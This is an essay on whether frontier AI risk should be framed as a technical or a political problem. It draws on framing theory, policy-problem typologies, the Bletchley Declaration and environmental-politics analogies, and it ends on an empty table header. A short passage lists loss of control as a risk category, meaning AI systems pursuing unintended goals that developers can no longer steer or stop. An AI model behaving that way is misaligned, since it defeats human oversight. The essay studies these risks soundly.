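# Framing frontier AI risk as a technical problem or a political one

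## Frontier AI, its risks and the people who describe them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have treated the risks of these systems as a distinct subject. Anyone who writes about these risks, whether a minister or a company's policy team, also takes a position on what kind of problem they are. Some writers see a technical problem, because they think everybody wants safe systems and we only have to find out how to build them. Others see a political problem, because people disagree about what the systems are for, who bears the burdens and who may decide. Readers who accept one description will find certain remedies obvious and may never think of the others.

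### The term and its history

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify because it does only one kind of task. Developing a leading model then cost tens of millions of pounds, and the government expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions or even billions, which largely explains why so few organisations do it. Because the definition is relative, a model that qualified in 2023 does not qualify now.

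The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before it became associated with danger. Brigitte Nerlich traced its history in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public from the weeks before the summit. The Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective "frontier" as pioneering or cutting-edge. She searched a news database and an index of academic papers and found "frontier AI" as a fixed phrase from about 2018, often in Chinese sources and in a neutral sense. The earliest academic article she found, from 2019, was by Chinese authors writing about medicine and healthcare.

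In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, published a paper on regulation that made danger part of the definition of frontier AI. It defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By September, the UK government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it took its definition of frontier AI almost word for word from a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues.

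Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let industry set the agenda. Nerlich's evidence contradicts his claim about who coined it, because the phrase was in print five years earlier. His complaint is more justified if it concerns the term's meaning, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, pointed out that most of the people who wrote the July paper came from outside OpenAI.

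The UK government used two definitions of frontier AI within a few months. Under the taskforce's definition, a model is frontier partly because it could be dangerous, while the discussion paper defined frontier AI by capability alone. Someone who doubts the danger can use the discussion paper's definition, but would concede part of the argument by using the taskforce's.

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that the term "frontier AI" does harm and that people should reject it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that the image of open land, there for the taking, was used to justify conquest and exploitation in American history and could be used that way again with AI. By contrast, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends the term for work on the most advanced models at a given moment, but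 warns that AI governance should not stop at those models. That seems a fair reason to keep the term, and the alternatives are hardly clearer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

### Three types of risk, and who deals with them

Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the discussion paper for Bletchley sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Misuse is intentional harm, such as a criminal group using a model to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its developers never gave it, and they can no longer steer or stop it. Societal harms include bias, unfair treatment and disruption of the labour market, and can come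 from ordinary use of a system that works as intended. The UK government also named an "overarching risk" that people will lose trust in the technology and so permanently forgo its benefits.

In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank identified another topic discussed at the summit, capabilities that appear unexpectedly as developers enlarge their models. This is less a harm in itself than a reason the other harms are hard to prevent. The sharpest dispute, he wrote, was over societal harm. Most of the civil-society groups in town for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead, and many of their members saw the summit's narrow scope as corporate capture of AI safety. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the complaint more gently, asking whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws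 him off his healthcare plan.

Stilgoe went further and called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary". He was judging the systems of 2023, and the risks need to be judged again with each new generation of models. A more general reply is that effects can be worth studying before they happen. Seth Lazar defends such study in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, provided it keeps to futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the societies that will use it.

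Developers train the models, test them and decide when to release them. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that promises certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability or risk. Safety institutes are public bodies that study and test models for a government. Britain's was originally called the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Governments and developers work closely together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting at Bletchley where leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leaders of ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI and Mistral AI. The people who describe the risk to the public are therefore often the people who build the systems, or officials who depend on developers for access.

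### What "safety" means

Developers and institutes both promise safety, but the word has no settled meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) saw no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field, even though the field is well funded and has influence with policymakers.

Fearnley and Habli explain how the meaning of "safety" spread. They start from safety science, the engineering tradition behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. Under its dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Even this narrow definition involves a value judgement, because engineers cannot determine by measurement how much risk is acceptable.

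They then apply the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of "concept creep", the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, to safety. The concept of safety has widened horizontally to cover new kinds of harm: systemic injustice (such as hiring software that discriminates) and existential risk (the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future). It has also widened vertically to cover milder harms. Older standards covered only injury, trauma and similar harms, whereas researchers now also count a chatbot user's anxiety or emotional dependence as a safety matter.

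Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the widening of "safety" is progress or decay. A wider concept pushes developers to look for harms they would have missed and to specify which harms a safety claim covers. It also causes disputes about where the field ends. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's ethics institute for AI, remarked after Bletchley that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Another problem is "safetywashing", the practice of passing off general gains in capability as gains in safety. Even so, governments as well as academics are pressing for a wider concept. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) describe a growing view that work on physical harm is necessary for AI but not enough.

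The term "AI safety" may stay vague because the vagueness is useful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate without agreeing on a definition. Wang compares two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety involves independent audits, limits on data use and protection from discrimination. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, it meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could meet either document's standard for safety without meeting the other's.

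According to Wang, loose agreement has a drawback. When limits on China's access to advanced chips are described as safety measures, they look like protection for everyone, and people can easily forget that rivalry with China may itself add to the danger. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a harsher, more general argument that misleading AI terms can systematically favour powerful actors. One of its examples is "bias", which presents discrimination as a technical glitch and hides the inequity behind it. If that is right, a single noun can imply a diagnosis of a problem. Whether "safety" does so depends on who is using it and for what, and only a close reading of particular texts can settle that.

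### How to read a text for its problem framing

A problem framing is the way a text presents what is wrong, what causes it, who is responsible and what should be done. The idea owes much to the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to pick out some aspects of reality and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember, in a way that favours a certain view. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. American news coverage of the Cold War, for instance, presented civil wars abroad as a problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression and recommended support for the other side.

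What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. Their disagreement was genuine, but hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and nobody argued about the frame that left this option out. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text does not prove an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

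In *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (2012), Carol Bacchi, who studies public policy, starts with a proposed remedy and works back to the problem it implies. If a government offers women training so that more of them win promotion, it implies that their lack of training holds them back. If the problem were employers' prejudice, it would call for a different remedy. Bacchi then asks what the policy takes for granted, where the idea came from, what it leaves unmentioned and what effects it has. Whereas Entman describes politicians who compete over frames, often deliberately, Bacchi sets intention aside and looks for assumptions that policymakers may not know they hold.

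She also wants analysts to ask the same questions about their own proposals, which is useful for critics of the AI industry. Someone who wants to break up the largest developers represents concentrated ownership as the problem, and may have nothing to say about whether a smaller company would control its models any better.

### A paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its fourth paragraph opens with the "particular safety risks" that arise at the frontier of AI.

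The signatories define the problem there as possible harm from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Harm to society at large comes up mainly as disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify. The issues arise, they say, "in part because those capabilities are not fully understood" and are hard to predict. The signatories make little moral judgement: they warn that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", but attribute it to the models' capabilities and don't blame any company, investor or government. They therefore call it especially urgent to understand the risks better and find ways to address them.

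Read with Bacchi's question in mind, that remedy implies that the problem is a lack of knowledge. The signatories mention "the acceleration of investment in technology" only as background, a reason to hurry with the research. Another drafter could have listed the same investment as a cause, and so as something that governments might slow or redirect. The paragraph doesn't address who decides to build these systems, how fast, or whether the people they affect have any say.

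The rest of the Declaration fills some of these gaps. Just before this paragraph, the signatories list human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that need attention. Later they say frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which developers should meet through testing and evaluation, and they encourage transparency. They promise risk-based policies and commend a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The Declaration does not mention a standing limit on the scale or speed of development, even as an option for later.

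This diagnosis can be defended. In 2023 nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model would have, so the diagnosis was true, if incomplete. A text that both Beijing and Washington had to sign was also unlikely to settle who should own the technology or hold it back. Bacchi's question still applies, because it concerns what the wording takes for granted, regardless of what the drafters privately thought. But the words "in part" leave room for other causes, and the signatories may have described only as much of the problem as all of them could accept.

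## What makes a risk a technical or a political problem

The research that governments promised at Bletchley can fill gaps in knowledge, but it solves the problem only if people agree on what to do with the results. A problem is technical when people agree on the goals and only need to find out what works, and political when they disagree about the goals, who bears the costs or who may decide. If all the residents of a town want clean water, they can leave the treatment plant to its engineers. But if they can't agree whether households or the farm upstream should pay for it, the engineers can't settle that disagreement by designing a better filter.

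A technical problem can be more complicated than a political one. Putting a man on the moon was enormously complex, yet the policy scholar Robert Hoppe, in *The social and political construction of public policy problems*, counts it as "doable" because it lacked the mixture of puzzlement and conflict that defeats policymakers elsewhere. By contrast, when abortion reached the political agenda in the Netherlands, doctors already had a new and fully safe technique, but the Dutch still argued about whether abortion was permissible, and later about under what conditions.

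### Certain knowledge and agreed values

In the 1990s Hoppe and Matthijs Hisschemöller drew up a table that separates how certain people are of the facts from how much they agree about values. *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (Hoppe, 2017) derives the table from a definition of a problem as a gap between what is and what ought to be. The examples below are Hoppe's, though Tuinstra and de Wit also use climate change in *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*. That text, a chapter of a Dutch course book, also gives scientists a role in each box of the table.

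| | Knowledge is fairly certain | Knowledge is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on goals and values | Structured problem, such as paving roads. Scientists solve it. | Moderately structured problem (ends), such as traffic safety or obesity. Scientists act as advocates. |
| People disagree on goals and values | Moderately structured problem (means), such as abortion or capital punishment. Scientists mediate. | Unstructured problem, such as climate change. Scientists help others to recognise it. |

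The word in brackets shows what people agree on. On the definitions used here, the upper row holds technical problems and the lower row political ones. Problems in the upper right-hand box can become political, though, even while everyone still wants the same result. Hoppe notes that when nobody knows which measure will work, people often start bargaining over who will pay for it and who will bear the risk if it fails.

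Whether a problem is "moderately structured" is independent of whether someone frames it moderately. A moderate framing is the view that people can solve the problem within existing institutions and the present course of AI development. Suppose everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe but nobody knows how to control a powerful model. That problem is moderately structured, yet someone could conclude from it that all development must stop until the knowledge exists, which is a radical position. Someone else could see an unstructured problem, full of clashing values, and still trust parliaments and courts to deal with it as they deal with others.

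Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, treat the four types of problem as judgements that people make and revise, not as inherent properties of a problem. One of Hoppe's examples is nuclear power in the Netherlands, an established technology whose side effects turned a structured problem into an unstructured one. Two people can also classify the same problem differently at the same time. Hoppe expects policymakers to favour classifying problems as structured, partly because they can then delegate the matter to experts, which is one way of moving it out of politics. They may be wrong about how much agreement there is, and asking the people affected will often show whether they are.

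### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg explained in *Science and Trans-Science* why more research cannot settle some questions of fact. He called a question "trans-scientific" if it can be stated in the language of science but not answered by science, and he found three reasons why that happens.

Some questions about risk would take too large an experiment to answer. Experiments at high doses indicated that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to confirm that increase directly at 95% confidence. Rare disasters are similarly hard to test. Engineers might calculate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident as one in ten million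 per reactor per year, but they cannot run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to check, and they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

In other cases the subject matter varies too much, especially when it is people. During the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, and no social science could predict one man's behaviour with any precision. Finally, some questions concern what is valuable rather than what is true. A letter to the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called the idea useful but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for AI because researchers may well find better ways to look inside a model, but no instrument will determine how much risk is worth taking.

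Weinberg used the proposed American supersonic airliner to show that a single controversy can raise different kinds of questions. He thought scientists could settle whether extra sunlight causes skin cancer, but could only partly answer how the exhaust would affect the ozone layer. Whether to build the aircraft depended on what people valued, and he thought the decision had to be political where their values differed.

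### Three decisions about frontier models

Detecting a dangerous capability is mostly a technical problem. Hardly anyone objects to finding out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but it is difficult to design tests that reveal this. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technological change.

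But values matter even here, because someone has to decide what to test for. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger asked in *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute) which technical experts could judge what makes a harm "significant". They recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. Engineers could fix the dummies once someone had asked whose safety the tests measured.

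Setting an acceptable level of risk is a political decision. Ziosi and colleagues follow established standards in separating risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, in which someone judges whether the risk is acceptable. An organisation chooses its criteria for that judgement earlier, at the planning stage, when it also decides which harms to emphasise and whom to consult. People disagree about these criteria, and the estimates for frontier models are uncertain, so the problem is currently unstructured. Better measurements would reduce the uncertainty but would not settle the disagreement about criteria.

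Deciding who may build frontier models is an unstructured problem too. It is uncertain whether a few closely watched developers are safer than many. Even if researchers settled that, people would still disagree about whether a private company should hold so much power, or whether one government should be able to grant it. Leaving the matter alone is also a choice, because it lets any company with enough money and chips build these models.

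### A stopping rule with numbers

A simple rule shows how far measurement can take a decision. Suppose a developer should stop work on a model if

p × L > B,

where p is the probability of a disaster if work goes on, L is the loss that the disaster would cause, and B is the benefit forgone by stopping. Dividing both sides by L gives a cut-off: the developer should stop if p is greater than B/L.

Suppose evaluators test a model and report that p, the probability of the loss, is 2%. One person thinks the loss would be 20 times as large as the benefit, so she would continue the work as long as p is below 1/20, or 5%. Another thinks the loss would be 100 times as large, so his cut-off is 1% and he would stop. The expected loss is 0.4 times the benefit on her view and twice the benefit on his. They reach different decisions from the same evaluation, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

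A company and a regulator may agree about what the disaster would do and still get different ratios. Suppose the developer's investors and customers would lose 20 units and everyone else would lose 80. A company that counts only its own side gets a ratio of 20, while a regulator who counts everybody gets 100. The evaluators can supply p, but they can't supply the ratio or say whose losses count. Economic models of growth and risk can make such weights explicit, though someone still has to choose them. People can also dispute the rule itself, because it allows a large gain for some people to justify a risk to others who never agreed to bear it.

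Evidence still matters a great deal. If the evaluators had found p to be 0.5%, both people would have carried on, and at 10% both would have stopped. Their different ratios affect the outcome only when p is between 1% and 5%, and engineers can sometimes move a case out of that range. Weinberg describes how this happened with radiation from nuclear plants. The permitted dose was controversial until engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of it or less, and regulators began to lower the standard. I think there is no better argument for using technical work on AI safety to resolve political conflict, since a safeguard that satisfies the most cautious party leaves little to dispute.

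### Dobbe's case against technical terms

The 2% in the example flatters the state of the art. In early 2025, 96 experts published the first International AI Safety Report, in which they conceded that the best available safety techniques had serious limitations and offered none of the quantitative estimates or guarantees found in other safety-critical fields. Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that this should surprise nobody, because the experts had framed the problem too narrowly. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that he associates above all with Nancy Leveson, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

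1. Safety is a property of a whole system, which includes operators, users, working rules and surroundings as well as software.
2. The dominant methods of AI safety act on the model or on software around it, such as filters. What they can improve is reliability, meaning how dependably the model produces acceptable outputs.
3. A reliable component does not guarantee a safe system, and a safe system does not need perfectly reliable components.
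4. Engineers derive safety requirements from a particular use and then work down to the components. A general-purpose model has no particular use, and its developers understand its workings too poorly to make up for that.
5. So nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in isolation, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

Dobbe supports the premise about reliability with two examples. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious user persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe would rather use simpler systems than general-purpose AI for many safety-critical jobs.

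The examples are convincing, but they show only that work on models is not enough. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent still removes one route to harm, regardless of the rest of the system. System safety is also a kind of engineering, so a reader could accept all of Dobbe's premises and conclude only that engineers need broader responsibilities. The argument becomes political where people disagree about what the whole system is for. For example, the police who use facial recognition and the people they track may have opposite ideas of what counts as a failure.

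Dobbe also asks who should be responsible for harm from malfunctions. The experts called it "unintended harm", with the user's intentions in mind. Dobbe argues that once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm, so they, rather than lay users, should be responsible for preventing it. Testing can't settle who should be responsible, even when it establishes what a developer knew.

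### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed also looking at risks from a structural perspective, by examining the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely. In many situations, they argued, the risk would stay about as high even if one person or company behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

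AI can itself change the structure. If it helped one state find another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so might escalate first in a crisis. The risk of nuclear war would then rise even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had at first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

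The stopping rule, under which developers stop when the expected loss exceeds the benefit, shows how competition can make a risk a political problem. Suppose two developers would share one unit of benefit equally, and a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units. If both stop, they give up one unit of benefit but remove a 2% risk, which is an expected loss of 2 units, so they should stop. If only one stops, the risk falls to perhaps 1.8%, and that developer gives up half a unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. Each therefore has a reason to continue if it expects the other to, even if both count everybody's losses and accept the same evaluation.

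Structural risk is not political by definition, since developers may all prefer to stop together and lack only a way to do it. But they would have to settle who inspects whom, who gives up the most and who may punish cheating, and they are likely to disagree. Within a country, legislatures and courts can impose an answer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have no such authority above them, but they take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which show that even rivals can sometimes restrain a technology, at least for a while.

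### What no political order can change

Defenders of a technical framing can reply that containing or understanding a powerful model would remain hard under any political order. A public laboratory or a workers' cooperative would face the same billions of opaque numbers as a private company, and a treaty would not help anyone interpret them. Dobbe's own evidence supports this, since he cites the experts' findings that developers had little understanding of how their models operate and that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. A different political order might give researchers more time and money, but their research would still have to succeed.

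That seems right, and critics who treat safety research as a distraction from politics have no good answer to it. But it applies only to people who intend to build such models. A society that decided not to build one would not need to contain it, and waiting ten years would give people that much longer to learn how. Politics therefore affects which technical problems people have to solve, and how soon.

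Most real problems are partly technical and partly political, and Hoppe acknowledges that the boxes in his own table are simplifications. Uber needed both a braking system that could distinguish real dangers from false alarms and managers who did not make engineers afraid to use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped. Vallor and Luger have no doubt that the British government needs a great deal of technical expertise.

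Political argument can also improve the engineering. Weinberg compared American reactors, to which engineers had added many safety systems under public pressure, with Soviet pressurised-water reactors, which had no containment shells until shortly before he wrote. The Soviet public had no automatic right to join the debate. Weinberg thought the American emphasis on safety was an advantage and gave public participation some of the credit, although he recognised that an influential expert committee might explain the difference just as well.

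### When a demand for evidence postpones the decision

One way to handle a mixed problem is to settle the facts first and then argue about values. Weinberg recommended something like this for his trans-scientific questions. This approach works less well when the facts may take years to establish and AI development continues in the meantime.

The disagreement became public during the dispute over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people who doubted that AI models could ever cause a catastrophe. According to AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, they argue that precautionary measures are often premature and too restrictive, and may block the benefits of AI. There is a respectable version of this view. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based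 AI Policy*, warn that evidence does not find its way into policymaking by itself. A government that regulates without evidence may burden harmless work and miss the real danger.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but they object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. In a blog version of the paper, they add that systematic biases shape the evidence the AI community produces. Companies also know far more about their own models than governments or outside researchers do, so those expected to supply the proof may be unable to get it.

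The burden of proof matters most when the chance of a disaster is small. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a disaster, and nobody can release a frontier model 300 times to test this. Proving that the chance is above 1% is no easier before a disaster has occurred. Work will therefore probably continue if critics must first prove the danger, and stop if the developer must first prove safety. Evaluators can narrow the uncertainty, but someone else has to make the political decision about what happens while it lasts.

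To judge whether people who ask for evidence about AI are acting in good faith, it is fairer to look at whether they also support ways of getting it than to rely on the history of tobacco. Casper and colleagues discuss 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify, study and deliberate about AI risks, and they find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to adopt more such policies. A government that adopts them, and sets a date for deciding on whatever evidence it then has, is using the delay to learn. If it demands proof but leaves developers to collect it, it is in effect allowing their work to continue.

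## Moderate and radical framings of the problem

A government that lets AI development continue while it collects evidence treats the present course as acceptable, at least for now. Someone with a moderate framing goes further and expects people to solve the problem on that course, using better tests, better safeguards and existing institutions. Someone with a radical framing thinks the institutions, the incentives or the course of development cause the problem, so no remedy that leaves them unchanged will work for long.

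A framing is moderate here if it takes the present course of AI development for granted, and radical if it questions that course. The labels do not imply that a view is sensible or extreme, since the moderate view would be reckless if the present course leads to disaster. A political framing can also be moderate, as when members of a parliament argue bitterly about who should pay for safety tests but all assume that companies will keep building larger models.

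### Fifty years of argument about the environment

Environmentalists had this argument long before anyone had it about AI. Douglas (2020), in *The Meaning of Growth*, found that analysts keep dividing environmental thought into radical and moderate camps under different names. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess wrote of deep and shallow ecology in 1973, and others prefer dark green and light green. Few of these labels are neutral. Dryzek (2013), in *The Politics of the Earth*, notes that one writer used only the labels "moderates" and "extremists", and that James Watt, a former US interior secretary, distinguished environmentalists from Americans.

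Dryzek, a political scientist, classifies environmental thinking more finely, by how it departs from industrialism. He defines industrialism as the commitment to producing ever more goods and services, and thinks liberals, Marxists and fascists all shared it. A departure can be reformist or radical, depending on how much change it seeks, and either prosaic or imaginative. Prosaic thinkers accept the "chessboard" of industrial society, with its governments, markets and experts, and look for solutions within it. Imaginative thinkers try to redefine the chessboard, for example by denying that a clean environment and a rich economy have to conflict.

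| | Prosaic | Imaginative |
|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Problem solving: adjust the present system, for instance by putting a price on pollution | Sustainability: redefine growth so that it no longer conflicts with the environment |
| Radical | Limits and survival: rein in economic growth before it exceeds what the Earth can support | Green radicalism: replace the basic structure of industrial society |

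"Limits and survival" counts as prosaic because the people who propose halting economic growth usually want a strong central government to do it on scientific advice, which Dryzek regards as a typically industrialist instrument. Halting growth would still be an enormous change and would shift a great deal of power. A person can therefore want a very different future and still rely on familiar authorities to bring it about.

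Douglas borrows much of Dryzek's method but also shows how it can go wrong. Support for the same remedy is poor evidence that people agree about the cause. Dryzek groups together three parties who take environmental problems seriously and expect technology to solve them: Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of environmental policy; George Monbiot, a British campaigner; and the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank. Dryzek includes Monbiot because he endorsed nuclear power. Douglas objects that Monbiot is an anti-capitalist who wants governments to restrict fossil fuels, whereas Lomborg attacks many such policies and the Breakthrough Institute rejects the whole philosophy of limits.

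### Ecological modernisation

In the 1980s a more comfortable view gained ground in Europe, that environmental protection and economic growth could go together. A paper mill that stops bleaching with chlorine pollutes less, and a car that burns less fuel is cheaper to run, so a strict standard may push industry towards changes that benefit everyone. In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*, Hajer studied this "ecological modernisation" through disputes over acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands. He described it as a new language of politics in which environmental management appears as a "positive sum game", where no side has to lose for another to gain.

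Ecological modernisation is imaginative but reformist, and Dryzek treats it as part of the quest for sustainability. *Ecological Modernisation as Cultural Politics* distinguishes three interpretations of it. The optimistic interpretation is institutional learning, in which institutions learn from their mistakes. The suspicious one is a technocratic project, in which experts manage the damage while the system that causes it continues. The third, cultural politics, concerns what kind of society people would be choosing if they accepted either of the first two.

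Dryzek explains why governments might prefer reformist positions even if nobody lobbied them. In a capitalist economy, a government has to maintain growth, because investors who dislike its policies can take their money elsewhere, and the government then loses votes and tax revenue in the recession that follows. He adds that investors often react this way because of their own beliefs about which policies are right, so the pressure partly depends on ideas that could change.

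Hammond argues in *Imagination and Critique in Environmental Politics* that environmentalism began as a radical rethinking of society, but that its mainstream has become reformist and treats the problem as a technical matter of meeting concrete targets. Whether that is a loss depends on the results. A target that cuts pollution does some good even if it leaves industrial society unchanged, but a movement that thinks only about targets may not notice when they are too weak for the problem.

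### Four questions for texts about AI

The questions below adapt this environmental distinction to frontier AI. They also draw on a checklist by Dryzek, reproduced in The Open University's *Evolving discourses concerning environmental decision making and sustainable development*. He looks at what a group of speakers recognise as real, which relationships they consider natural, whom they see as able to act and from what motives, and which metaphors they use (calling the planet a spaceship, for instance, implies that it needs a crew).

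| Question | Moderate answer | Radical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cause lie? | In a faulty model, a malicious user, a mistake or a gap in knowledge | In competition, ownership, institutions or the course of development |
| Who must change? | Safety teams, users, and regulators acting much as they do for other products | Those who direct or finance development, or the states that allow it |
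| Is the course of development open to question? | No, people need only make it safe | Yes, people could slow it, redirect it or give it up |
| What remedy do the writers name? | Tests, filters, standards, reporting, or limits that lift once safeguards are in place | Standing limits, different owners or a different purpose |

The questions about cause and change need separate answers because people often accept blame without accepting a duty to act, or the reverse. *How can policy and policymaking foster climate justice?*, a review of 108 studies, describes research on television coverage of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. That research found little sign that the American, Canadian or Chinese government would both admit fault and lead the effort to fix the problem. Canada accepted responsibility for harm but not for leadership. The United States shared blame for the harm with other rich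 countries and criticised China for the lack of progress, while China blamed countries like the United States.

People can also agree on a remedy without agreeing on what the problem is. Stevenson (2015), in *Contemporary Discourses on the Environment-Economy Nexus*, identified three outlooks among people who had written about the economy and the environment. Supporters of two of them agreed strongly that wealthy countries need to move away from growth-based economies, but only one group clearly agreed that growth is itself a major social and environmental problem. The other group was much keener on a shorter working week.

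A framing is radical overall if its authors attribute the problem to institutions, incentives or the course of development and say that these must change. It is moderate if they think the problem can be solved without such changes, and mixed if some of their answers are moderate and others radical. If they leave a question unanswered, the entry is "not stated". For example, the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration is moderate about the cause and the remedy, but the signatories never say whether the course of development is open to question, and it would be unfair to answer for them.

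The word "moderate" covers a wide range of views. The Open University describes a map of views on sustainable development by Hopwood, Mellor and O'Brien, which separates supporters of the status quo from reformers. Supporters of the status quo accept some change but believe present arrangements can overcome the problems they see. Reformers criticise current policy and see problems mounting, but neither group seeks fundamental change. On AI, a company that considers its own tests sufficient and a legislator who wants to make independent tests compulsory are both moderates, though they may be fierce opponents.

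### A terrible harm with no stated cause

People who expect the worst harm do not always want the deepest change, as the *Statement on AI Risk* shows. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as many of the field's leading researchers.

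The signatories warned of extinction, the most severe harm possible, but they did not name a cause or say who should do what. A chief executive could sign the statement and approve a larger model the same day without contradicting it. The statement was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about causes and remedies could still agree in public that the danger was worth taking seriously. This vagueness suited moderates, but because it was meant to accommodate disagreement, it is not a moderate diagnosis of the problem.

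Critical scholars of AI often write about less sweeping harms, such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, but trace them to much deeper causes, namely inequality and the people who control technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, as its example of this group. Two other texts combine catastrophe with a deep cause: *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of extinction, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

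| | No cause stated, or a cause in the model or its user | A cause in institutions, incentives or the course of development |
|---|---|---|
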